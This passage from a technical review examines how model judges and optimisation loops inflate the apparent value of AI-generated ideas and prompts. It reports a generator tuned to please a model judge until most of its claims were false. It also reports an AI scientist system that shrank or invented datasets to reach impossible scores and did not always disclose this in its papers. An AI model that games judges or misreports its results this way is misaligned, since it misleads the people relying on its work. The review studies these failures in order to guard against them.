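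variance of the panel's error = e² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding judges brings the variance closer to ρe² but never below it. Dividing e² by this variance gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. Survey statisticians credit this formula to Leslie Kish and have long used it for interviews in which neighbours give similar answers.

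Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6.

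The table applies this correlation to the less accurate judge from the earlier examples, whose errors are three times as large as the differences between proposals. The pool has 100 candidates, and the figures are in units of s.

| Number of judges | True value of pick, independent judges | Overstatement, independent judges | True value of pick, ρ = 0.39 | Overstatement, ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
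| 1 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Nine independent judges would more than double the value of the pick, but nine as alike as Kohli's would raise it by about 40%. Going from three such judges to nine would add very little.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a limit on the overstatement that also holds when the errors on different candidates are related. If the panel's error has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the overstatement averages at most √(2v ln n), plus any error that all the candidates share. The average value lost by not choosing the best candidate is at most twice that square root. For the nine correlated judges in the table, the limit on the overstatement is 6.2 and the actual overstatement is 4.6, so the limit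 is useful as a guarantee but would be too large as a correction.

In Kohli's experiment, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A laboratory can't just use the best judge, because it needs correct answers to identify it. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. The exception was one unstable method, which did better than that on one dataset and worse than a plain majority on another.

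All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing one judge from each developer made the panel slightly less independent, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation, to 0.46. Panels of ten people, simulated from the human labels, were worth four to six independent votes, so people share errors too, but less than the judges do.

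Kohli tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the correlation might be different for judgments of long proposals. The correlation also doesn't exactly measure how much shared errors affect the choice within one pool. If all the judges overrate every proposal in the pool by the same amount, their errors are correlated but the choice is unaffected.

Asking one model several times is cheaper than using several models but gives even less independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026) reports that repeated sampling adds little when errors are correlated. Giving different judges the same written criteria may also make them less independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three general language models each repeated 80 or 81 of 84 errors that a specialised scoring model had made with high confidence. For a second scoring model, they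 repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would be expected.

One explanation in that paper is that the criteria pointed clearly to one answer, so every judge who followed them missed a human label that departed from it. If so, some of the errors come from the criteria, and a more varied panel would not remove them. Some of the human labels were also debatable. On one group of datasets, the human raters were unanimous on only 5 of the 72 items that the second scoring model got wrong.

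Panels still help somewhat. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it. Combining them worked better when the models had differed from the start of training rather than only in the final stage. Even then, all the models shared some failures that a generator could still exploit.

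### Errors that scores alone cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab proved that a laboratory cannot detect errors the judges share from their scores alone, without outside information or further assumptions. Suppose five judges all give a proposal an 8. It may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5, with every judge overrating it by 3. Adding any amount to a proposal's true value and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

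Disagreement between judges reflects only the individual part of their errors. For example, two panels might each have five judges, each with an error variance of 1. In the first panel, 0.9 of that variance is shared and 0.1 is individual. The variance between the judges' scores averages only 0.08, yet the panel's error has a variance of 0.92. In the second panel, where the proportions are reversed, the judges disagree nine times as much, but the variance of the panel's error is only 0.28. A laboratory that sends a proposal to human experts only when its model judges disagree would miss the errors that all of them make. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that using disagreement to choose which examples people should label was no better than choosing at random.

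Outside information has errors too. Researchers often treat a stronger model or a human rating as the truth and measure the judges against it. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in this reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, as happens in the résumé study when a human rating is wrong. They suggest using two references whose errors are unrelated, so that the covariance between the errors measured against each one reflects only the judges' own errors. They consider this most credible when the references work differently, such as an exact check and a separate judge. Exact checks rarely exist for research proposals, so a laboratory would have to use something like experts' opinions and the results of finished experiments, both of which are expensive.

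This method fails without warning if a reference shares the judges' bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes an estimator of how much bias they share, which assumes that a single common factor causes all the correlation. Every real panel the researchers tried failed a preliminary test of this single-factor model, so the estimator remains unvalidated.

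Other methods rely on assumptions instead of references. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that some assumptions are unavoidable, because with three or more score levels the ratings of model judges alone don't determine the true ranking. *CARE* (ICML 2026) assumes a particular structure in which hidden factors, such as a preference for long answers, affect several judges at once. It separates these factors from quality without correct answers, and it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks.

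This is compatible with Afrin and Shihab's proof, which leaves room for structural assumptions. Kohli argues that methods of this kind can't create independent votes that the judges don't have, but has not tested them. A laboratory that used CARE on its proposals would rely on the assumed structure to separate good ideas from ideas that all its judges overrate. Both kinds of idea could produce the same scores, so the laboratory could check the assumption only by carrying out some of the proposals, including some the judges rated low.

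## What happened when chosen AI proposals were tested

Carrying out proposals can reveal errors that all the judges share and that their scores therefore miss. Few researchers have tested more than one or two AI-generated ideas this way, because a single idea can take weeks of work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid researchers to carry out 43 ideas from the 2024 Stanford study, 24 from the ideation agent and 19 from human experts.

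### Forty-three ideas carried out

Sixty-six researchers started and 43 finished. One project stopped because its idea was too vague to carry out, and the others who dropped out had personal reasons. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. If they had picked the ideas themselves, they would probably have taken the ones that looked best.

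Each participant had three months to write the code, run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 other researchers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviews per project. Si and colleagues compared their scores with the ones reviewers had given the same ideas as proposals in 2024.

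| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. Their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores did, and this difference was statistically significant for every measure.

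It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. When each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the finished human projects scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when scores are averaged for each idea, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the two groups would differ after execution, and they concluded that 43 projects were too few to confirm it. Both groups averaged an overall score of 4 or less, below the 6 needed for acceptance at a major conference on the reviewers' scale.

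### Whether selection caused the drop

The agent chose from about 200 distinct ideas per topic, while each human expert submitted one. In the 2024 survey of these experts by Si and colleagues, 37 of the 49 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The human ideas were therefore close to typical for the people who wrote them.

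This fits the optimizer's curse, in which only the selected ideas disappoint. But the scores in the "before" columns did not determine the selection, because human reviewers gave them after a Claude model had picked the ideas in a tournament. The selection would inflate the reviewers' ratings only if they made errors similar to the Claude model's.

The Claude judge and the reviewers agreed too little for shared errors to explain much of the drop of 1.98. The judge's accuracy of 53.3% against the reviewers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 between its ratings and theirs. If the judge picked seven of 200 ideas per topic, the reviewers' overall scores for those seven would be about 0.3 points higher than for random ideas. Even if shared errors caused that whole increase, they would explain only a small part of the drop. The estimate is rough and probably too low, since many of the ideas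 used to measure the 53.3% had already passed the same judge.

Luck in the 2024 reviews could explain more. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 5.38 overall as proposals, compared with 4.83 for all 49 tournament winners and 5.32 for the 49 ideas that one of the researchers had picked by hand. Some of this lead was probably luck, which new reviewers would not repeat. The human ideas in the execution study had, if anything, been slightly unlucky, scoring below their group's average on three of the four measures. If all these differences were luck, and the tournament winners are the right comparison, luck would explain 48% of the extra loss on the overall score, 43% on effectiveness, 34% on excitement and 10% on novelty. These are upper limits, because some of the lead was probably real. With the hand-picked ideas as the comparison, the figure for the overall score is only 12%.

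### Weaknesses that only execution revealed

Another explanation is that the AI ideas had practical flaws that reviewers could not see, or did not weigh, in a proposal. One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist. Six others proposed evaluations by native speakers or other human raters, which participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In 2024, a reviewer of one of these six proposals had said that its planned study with native speakers could be a major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised its absence. Participants never had to make this change to a human idea. But when Si and colleagues removed the six ideas, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups.

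The reviewers also judged different things at the two stages. Without results, many assumed that the method would work. One said their enthusiasm depended on the experiments showing "significant improvements", and another called the outcome hard to predict. Once results were available, nearly all reviewers discussed them. They also commented much more on missing baselines, weak evaluation and computing costs.

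Ratings that assume success are too high for most ideas, human or AI. The overestimate seems to have been larger for the AI ideas, perhaps because their potential benefits looked greater. In 2024, reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers described human ideas as more practical and closer to existing work. One reviewer wrote that an idea would not be groundbreaking "but it will probably work". Reviewers often criticized the AI ideas for vague methods, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions.

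Failed experiments don't explain the full-point drop in novelty as easily, since an idea can be new and still not work. Perhaps ideas that sounded new in outline looked more familiar once someone had filled in the details. Differences in the quality of the work don't seem to explain the gap either. Participants spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours against 113) but were more familiar with the topics, and reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the proposal.

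Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a bias in favour of model-written proposals as a group, and a smaller part from selection. The study's design cannot separate the two causes. Separating them would require a third group, made up of AI ideas drawn at random from the 200 per topic, and ideally a fourth in which each human expert wrote several ideas and submitted the best one.

In the study, reviewers' ratings of proposals were also poor predictors of how well the ideas turned out. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas, it was −0.32. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for their overall scores could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, an idea rated one standard deviation above average as a proposal would on average score only 0.3 standard deviations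 above average after execution. The correlations are probably lower because the AI ideas had already passed a selection and because only one person carried out each idea, so the final score also reflects that person's skill and luck.

### Claims that a computer can check

Studies like this will stay small because each idea takes a hundred hours. Yang and Shi avoided that work by having models make claims that a computer can check by looking up the answer. NAS-Bench-201 is a public table of the measured accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks, which cover every combination of the allowed parts. HPOBench includes a similar table for 30,000 configurations of a simpler network.

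Each claim is about how two design choices interact. For example, a model-generated claim might be that a certain operation on one connection helps less when another connection is missing. In NAS-Bench-201, a claim counts as true if the effect differs in the stated direction by at least 2 percentage points on all three image datasets. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true, so random guesses would be right about 11% of the time.

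A model could score well by making only obvious claims. To allow for this, Yang and Shi asked a panel of other language models how likely every possible claim was, and adjusted the answers to match how often such claims are true. *Excess truth* is the number of true claims in a run minus the number the panel expected:

R = sum over all claims of (T − π)

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability that the claim is true. A claim with a π of 30% adds 0.7 if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false.

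In the baseline procedure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote ten claims in one call. In the alternative, it drafted 30 claims, and a separate call kept ten, with instructions to choose claims it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Yang and Shi preregistered the comparison and ran each procedure 24 times. They later compared other ways of choosing ten claims from the same drafts.

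| How the ten claims were chosen | Share true | Excess truth per run |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly, no selection | 79% | 1.10 |
| Random ten of the 30 drafts | 75% | 1.32 |
| Believed by the model, doubted by others | 83% | 2.87 |
| Most likely to be true (separate set of drafts) | 82% | 0.91 |

Selecting claims that others would doubt raised excess truth, the number of true claims beyond what the panel expected, by 1.77 per run. About eight claims in ten were true with or without this selection, but the panel had expected about 6.8 true claims per direct run and only 5.4 per run with selection. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing less obvious claims, and only a little came from a higher share of true ones.

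Selection also raised the share of true claims from 75% in the drafts to 83% among the claims the model kept, whichever of the two rules it used. This was about a third of the possible improvement, since each pool contained about 22 true claims and a perfect judge could have kept ten true ones every time. For a laboratory that only wants true claims, picking the ones most likely to be true worked as well as the other rule. Picking likely claims produced little excess truth, though, because the panel also expected those claims to be true.

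### How firm the gain is

Yang and Shi noticed this procedure when they rescored 19 evaluations of different procedures. The best result among 19 may be due to luck, so they tested the procedure again. The gain was 1.98 in the original 8 runs and 1.77 in 24 new ones, which suggests that luck played only a small part.

Repeated claims weaken this result, as the 240 claims that the procedure kept included only 93 different ones. The largest contribution came from a false claim that the direct runs often made and the procedure avoided. The panel considered it almost certain, and it missed the 2-point threshold on one dataset by 0.07 points. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the gain over the original direct runs was only 0.07. This is a harsh test, since removing the largest contributors biases the result towards zero. But when Yang and Shi allowed for chance in which claims came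 up, as well as in the runs, the 90% interval for the gain widened from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. With that allowance, the gain was no longer significant when measured against Sonnet's own separate estimates of how likely the claims were, instead of the panel's.

It is also unclear how the selection worked. Sonnet's separate estimates were 55% or higher for only 27% of the kept claims and 45% of the rejected ones, so it does not seem to have followed its instruction literally. Yang and Shi found the procedure in one of two optimisation attempts and confirmed it only with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201. When they applied the rule to claims by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it did better than picking the most likely claims by 1.08 on NAS-Bench-201 but did worse by 0.23 on HPOBench. Both tables are public, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training.

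Even with exact checking, test results did not always help the models make true claims. In another part of the study, the models could read the results of 100 small experiments before making their claims. On HPOBench, this raised GPT-6 Astra's share of true claims from 89% to 94%. On NAS-Bench-201, it lowered Astra's share from 69% to 50% and Sonnet's from 79% to 45%. Each experiment changed one network, and the result often reflected peculiarities of that network. Sonnet's claims were true 24% of the time when the experiments contradicted its own estimates and 56% of the time when the two agreed.

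### Tuning the generator to please a judge

Yang and Shi also had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the generation procedure to raise the scores given by a judge, another instance of Opus, which rated sets of claims from 1 to 10 for novelty and for quality. Opus tuned the procedure with Sonnet as the generator on NAS-Bench-201, and the researchers then applied it unchanged to two other generators and to HPOBench. The score increases in the table come from a second round of judging, which covered all six cases.

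| Table and generator | Share true, direct | Share true, tuned procedure | Increase in judge's score (scale 2 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 79% | 43% | 0.67 |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 87% | 28% | 0.62 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 0.67 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 1.42 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 90% | 42% | 1.92 |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 0.46 |

The share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%, while the judge's scores rose by less than two points out of 20. The tuned procedure prohibited two kinds of claims because experts would find them obvious, but those kinds were the most often true. On NAS-Bench-201, the remaining kind rose from 3% of Sonnet's claims before tuning to 74% afterwards, and only 7% of all possible claims of this kind are true.

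On HPOBench, claims of the same kind were also less often true after tuning. All claims from the tuned procedure were of the less obvious kind, and 35% to 43% of them were true, compared with 80% to 96% of such claims from the same models without tuning. On NAS-Bench-201, Yang and Shi could not separate this effect from the change in the kind of claims, because the untuned models made almost no claims of the less obvious kind.

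The judge's preference depended on more than persuasive writing. When Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation that came with each claim, the judge still preferred the tuned sets in four of the six cases, always for their novelty. GPT-6 Astra, as a second judge, rated the tuned sets higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six cases, so their total scores were hardly higher. Scores for single sets were also unstable. When Opus judged the same sets twice, the correlation between its two scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.62 within each group, although the group averages were similar. A laboratory could therefore see the same average advantage each time it repeated the rating, and conclude that the tuned procedure was better.

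Excess truth did not always reflect the damage. For Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, it rose with tuning, partly because the panel had also doubted the false claims, so those claims lowered it only slightly. Yang and Shi therefore count a gain in excess truth as an improvement only if the share of true claims is at least 80% of the comparison's.

### Why selection helped in one case and did harm in the other

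The relationship between the judge's score and the truth mattered more than the amount of searching, which was too small to explain the difference. Opus compared only about nine rewritten procedures on the judge's score, with six runs each, while some AI-generated pools contain thousands of candidates. In an earlier trial, the judge tended to give higher novelty ratings to claims the panel thought less likely (a correlation of −0.58), and unlikely claims are more often false. Its quality ratings rose with the number of true claims (0.53), but the rewriting raised the total more easily through novelty. This is the case described earlier in which the judge rewards a feature that tends to come with low value.

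Tuning also changed what the generator wrote, which does more harm than choosing badly from a good pool. When Sonnet drafted 30 claims freely, three-quarters were true, so even a random choice would have given a laboratory mostly true claims. After tuning, the procedure still selected ten of 20 drafts, but the generator had been told from the start to avoid the most likely claims.

Opus wrote the helpful selection rule while optimising a score that counted only claims the table showed to be true. The first version of that score had a flaw, but unlike the judge's score, it still depended on whether claims were true. The model could apply the rule without knowing which claims were true, but the researchers needed that information to find the rule and learn that it worked. A laboratory could not develop a rule this way for proposals that nobody has carried out.

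Yang and Shi describe the harmful procedure as a case study because it came from a single optimisation attempt. It shows that tuning for a judge can do serious harm, but not how often this happens. Their claims are also much narrower than research proposals, whose value depends on more than whether a prediction is true.

### How many ideas systems generate, test and confirm

Published counts rarely allow a fair estimate of how often AI-generated ideas succeed, because researchers usually test only the ideas they ranked highest. Robin's developers first tested five drugs out of 30, and DeepScientist's developers reported 21 innovations from about 5,000 ideas. People carried out 24 of the Stanford agent's roughly 1,400 distinct ideas. Si and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen projects in full, five from AI ideas and three from human ones. The projects' overall scores ranged from 2.3 to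 5.3, below the 6 needed for acceptance.

Yang and Shi's counts are more complete because the computer checked every draft. The procedure that drafted about 30 claims per run produced 709 claims over 24 runs, of which about 530 were true. It kept 240, of which 198 were true. Only 93 of the kept claims were different from one another, and 68 of those were true, so counting each claim once lowers the success rate from 83% to 73%. A system that reports every confirmed result separately can likewise make its success rate look higher by confirming the same easy idea several times.

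Random choices from the same drafts make it possible to tell whether the selection helped. They show that 75% of the claims would have been true without it. The published counts for Robin, DeepScientist and the Stanford agent include no such comparison, so even a high success rate among their top-ranked ideas would not show that the ranking had helped.

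## Choosing results repeatedly on the same test

Yang and Shi could look up whether each claim was true. Most systems that test their own ideas get only a score on a limited number of questions, and many reuse the same questions to make repeated choices. Prompt optimizers, which improve the instructions given to a language model, do this, and so do agents that rewrite their own code. Each round is another choice among noisy results, so the overstatement can build up.

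### One round of the loop

Hu and Tang studied simple loops of this kind. In each round, a model receives four questions it got wrong and writes four rewrites of its instruction. If the best-scoring rewrite beats the current version, or *incumbent*, it becomes the new incumbent. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance.

The model that writes the rewrites is the generator, and the test is the judge. A rewrite's rating is its measured gain, which is its score minus the incumbent's score on the same questions. Its true value is the gain it would show on an unlimited number of questions. Hu and Tang's random-effects model splits the measured gain into three parts:

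measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The shared error is the incumbent's luck, which doesn't affect the ranking of the rewrites. So on fresh questions, the normal formula gives the expected overstatement of the best-scoring rewrite if e² is replaced with (1 − ρ)e², where ρ is the shared fraction of the error variance.

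The error e depends on the number of test questions. A question affects the measured gain only if exactly one of the two versions gets it right. If that happens on one question in ten, e is about 7.9 percentage points with 16 questions (√(0.1/16)) and 2.0 points with 256. With four rewrites, an s of 7 points and a ρ of 0.5, the overstatement is 3.6 points with 16 questions and 0.3 points with 256.

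### Why accepted changes are overstated more

The formula covers the best-scoring rewrite whether or not the loop accepts it. Greedy acceptance adds a second selection because it keeps only rewrites with a positive measured gain, and any such threshold favours lucky ones. If a single rewrite lowers the model's true accuracy by exactly e, the loop still accepts it 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement error averages 1.53e, so the rewrite appears, on average, to improve the score by 0.53e.

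More rewrites per round make this worse if none of them improves accuracy. With four such rewrites and independent errors, at least one looks like an improvement in half of the rounds. If this continued for 20 rounds, with fresh questions each time, accuracy would fall by about 10e, even though every accepted change showed a gain when tested.

In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the best instruction so far, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

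Hu and Tang tested the model on real loops by estimating μ and s in separate pilot runs, then comparing its predictions with the changes that loops accepted in their first round. With 16 test questions, the model predicted an overstatement of 6.0 points for the best rewrite in general and 9.0 points for accepted rewrites. The actual average for accepted rewrites was 9.1 points. The predictions were less accurate on some individual tasks. On one task the model predicted 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9, while on another it predicted 7.0 and the actual overstatement was 12.9. Each of these two tasks had four to six accepted changes.

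### What happened over complete runs

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, with its design and hypotheses fixed in advance. It used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and three tasks: TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer expected), Banking77 (sorting customers' messages to a bank) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each combination in the table had eight runs. The real gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on 600 held-out questions, and the gap is the final test score minus held-out accuracy. Both are in percentage points.

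| Model and task | Real gain, 16 test questions | Gap, 16 test questions | Real gain, 256 test questions | Gap, 256 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final test score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on the fourth, Banking77. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions raised their test scores by 12.5 points without improving the model.

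A larger test also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose by 10.5 points. On GSM8K, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The larger test requires sixteen times as many evaluations.

### Lucky incumbents

The model assumes fresh questions in every round, but these loops reuse the same ones, as most systems do. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% happens to score 75% on the 16 test questions and becomes the incumbent. A new instruction with a true accuracy of 65% must beat 75% on those same questions, so the loop will probably reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*.

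The bar keeps out good rewrites as well as bad ones, so lock-in could help or hurt. The height of the bar is also uncertain, because a rewrite that resembles the incumbent may get the same questions right by luck, and that luck then cancels out of the comparison.

Some of the evidence fits lock-in. With 16 test questions, the gains from changes accepted after an earlier acceptance were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the fresh-question model. After ten or more rounds, the incumbent's score was still 13.6 points too high once the starting instruction's luck on the same questions was subtracted. In runs with 256 test questions, the share of rewrites that looked better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20.

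In those late rounds, 16% of rewrites beat the incumbent on the held-out questions, but only 2.3% beat it by more than 1.8 points, which is about the standard error of that measurement. Most of the improvements the loops appear to have missed may therefore be noise.

Drawing new test questions in every round would remove the hidden bar. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs of 64 questions each. The loops accepted twice as many changes as those that reused questions, but their real gain was smaller, at 14.4 points against 21.3. The fresh-question runs also produced fewer usable rewrites per round, so we can't conclude from this small trial that reusing questions protects a loop. Nobody has yet separated the effect of lock-in from the other things that change over a run.

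### Newer models and prompt optimizers

Measured gains were still inflated with a better generator. When Hu and Tang used the newer Qwen3.5-4B and started it from a competent instruction, the loops with 16 test questions showed average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the average gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first half, so they treat the combined result as exploratory.

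They also examined two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA has a model analyze its failures and revise the instruction, then returns the version that scores best on a reused set of validation questions. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Optimizer and task | Validation questions | Gain on validation questions | Real gain |
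|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, the largest overstatement was about 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2. The MIPROv2 figure is uncertain, and the drop in its overstatement with 256 questions was not significant. These results show that an optimizer's own validation score is not a reliable measure of progress. They don't undermine GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.

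GEPA's real gain was about the same with 16 questions as with 256. Both versions had a budget of 2,250 evaluations, so the 16-question version collected 91 candidate programs and the 256-question version only 9. The extra candidates seem to have made up for the smaller test, though the resulting score was far more inflated. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the model predicted. One likely reason is that GEPA had already used the same questions to select the candidates in its pool.

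### Systems that choose which of their own results to publish

AI scientist systems carry out whole research projects, from idea to finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines how two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose among their own experiments. Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into training data, validation data for choosing between versions, and test data for one final measurement. In both systems, the component that picks the best experiment has access to the test results.

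To test whether this affects the choice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects, each with five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then swapped the test scores so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score, and the worst had the best. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments as before. Each system made 200 choices under each condition.

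| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the fifth-ranked experiment with the original scores, but chose it about half the time once that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less.

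The experiment shows that test scores drive the choice, but it doesn't measure how inflated the published results are. The test set had 10,000 questions, so an accuracy score has a standard deviation of at most half a point. Picking the best of five equally good experiments would overstate the result by at most 0.6 points on average. The overstatement can be larger with small tests, and these systems sometimes made their tests smaller. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems data with so many wrong labels that no honest method should have scored much above 70% or 80%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded that limit in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. In those five runs it had shrunk the dataset or invented a new one, and its papers did not always disclose this.

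Readers of the finished paper can hardly detect such selection. Luo and colleagues asked a Gemini model to identify selective reporting in a set of projects, half of which had it. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, and 70% when also given the code and the logs of every run. Even with the logs, it wrongly flagged 27% of the projects without selective reporting. They recommend that journals require code and logs for AI-generated papers. They tested only two systems, on a single artificial machine-learning task.

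### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A stricter rule might help if greedy acceptance keeps too many bad changes, and Hu and Tang tested several. Their *Bayes gate* uses a pilot run to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation s of rewrites' true gains, and accepts a rewrite only if its expected true gain is positive given its measured gain. With independent errors, this means the measured gain must exceed −μe²/s², where e is the standard error of the measured gain. For the smaller model on TREC, the pilot estimates for later rounds were −9.4 points for μ and 7.1 for s, so with 16 questions a rewrite would need a measured gain of about 12 points. *Select-then-confirm* picks the best rewrite on one half of the test questions and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

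In single decisions with 16 fresh questions, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, while the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28 and select-then-confirm by 0.06. The gate did better than greedy acceptance mainly because it accepted changes less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful, about the same share as for greedy acceptance.

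Neither rule beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, loops with the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and loops with select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which could be chance. The gate did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run. A conventional significance test for each change did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one, because it rejected most of the large early improvements. The experiments don't establish why results differed between single decisions and whole runs. One possible reason is that an incumbent with a lucky score is already hard to beat, so a stricter rule adds little protection and rejects some real gains.

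### PACE, a test for each change

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a different, stricter kind of rule. It compares the new version with the incumbent one question at a time, skips questions that both get right or both get wrong, and treats each remaining question as a bet on the new version. It starts with one unit of money and stakes half of what it has on each bet. Its money is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version is right and halved if the incumbent is right. PACE accepts the change if the money reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

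If the new version is no better than the incumbent, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the money does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 5%, even though PACE checks after every question and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

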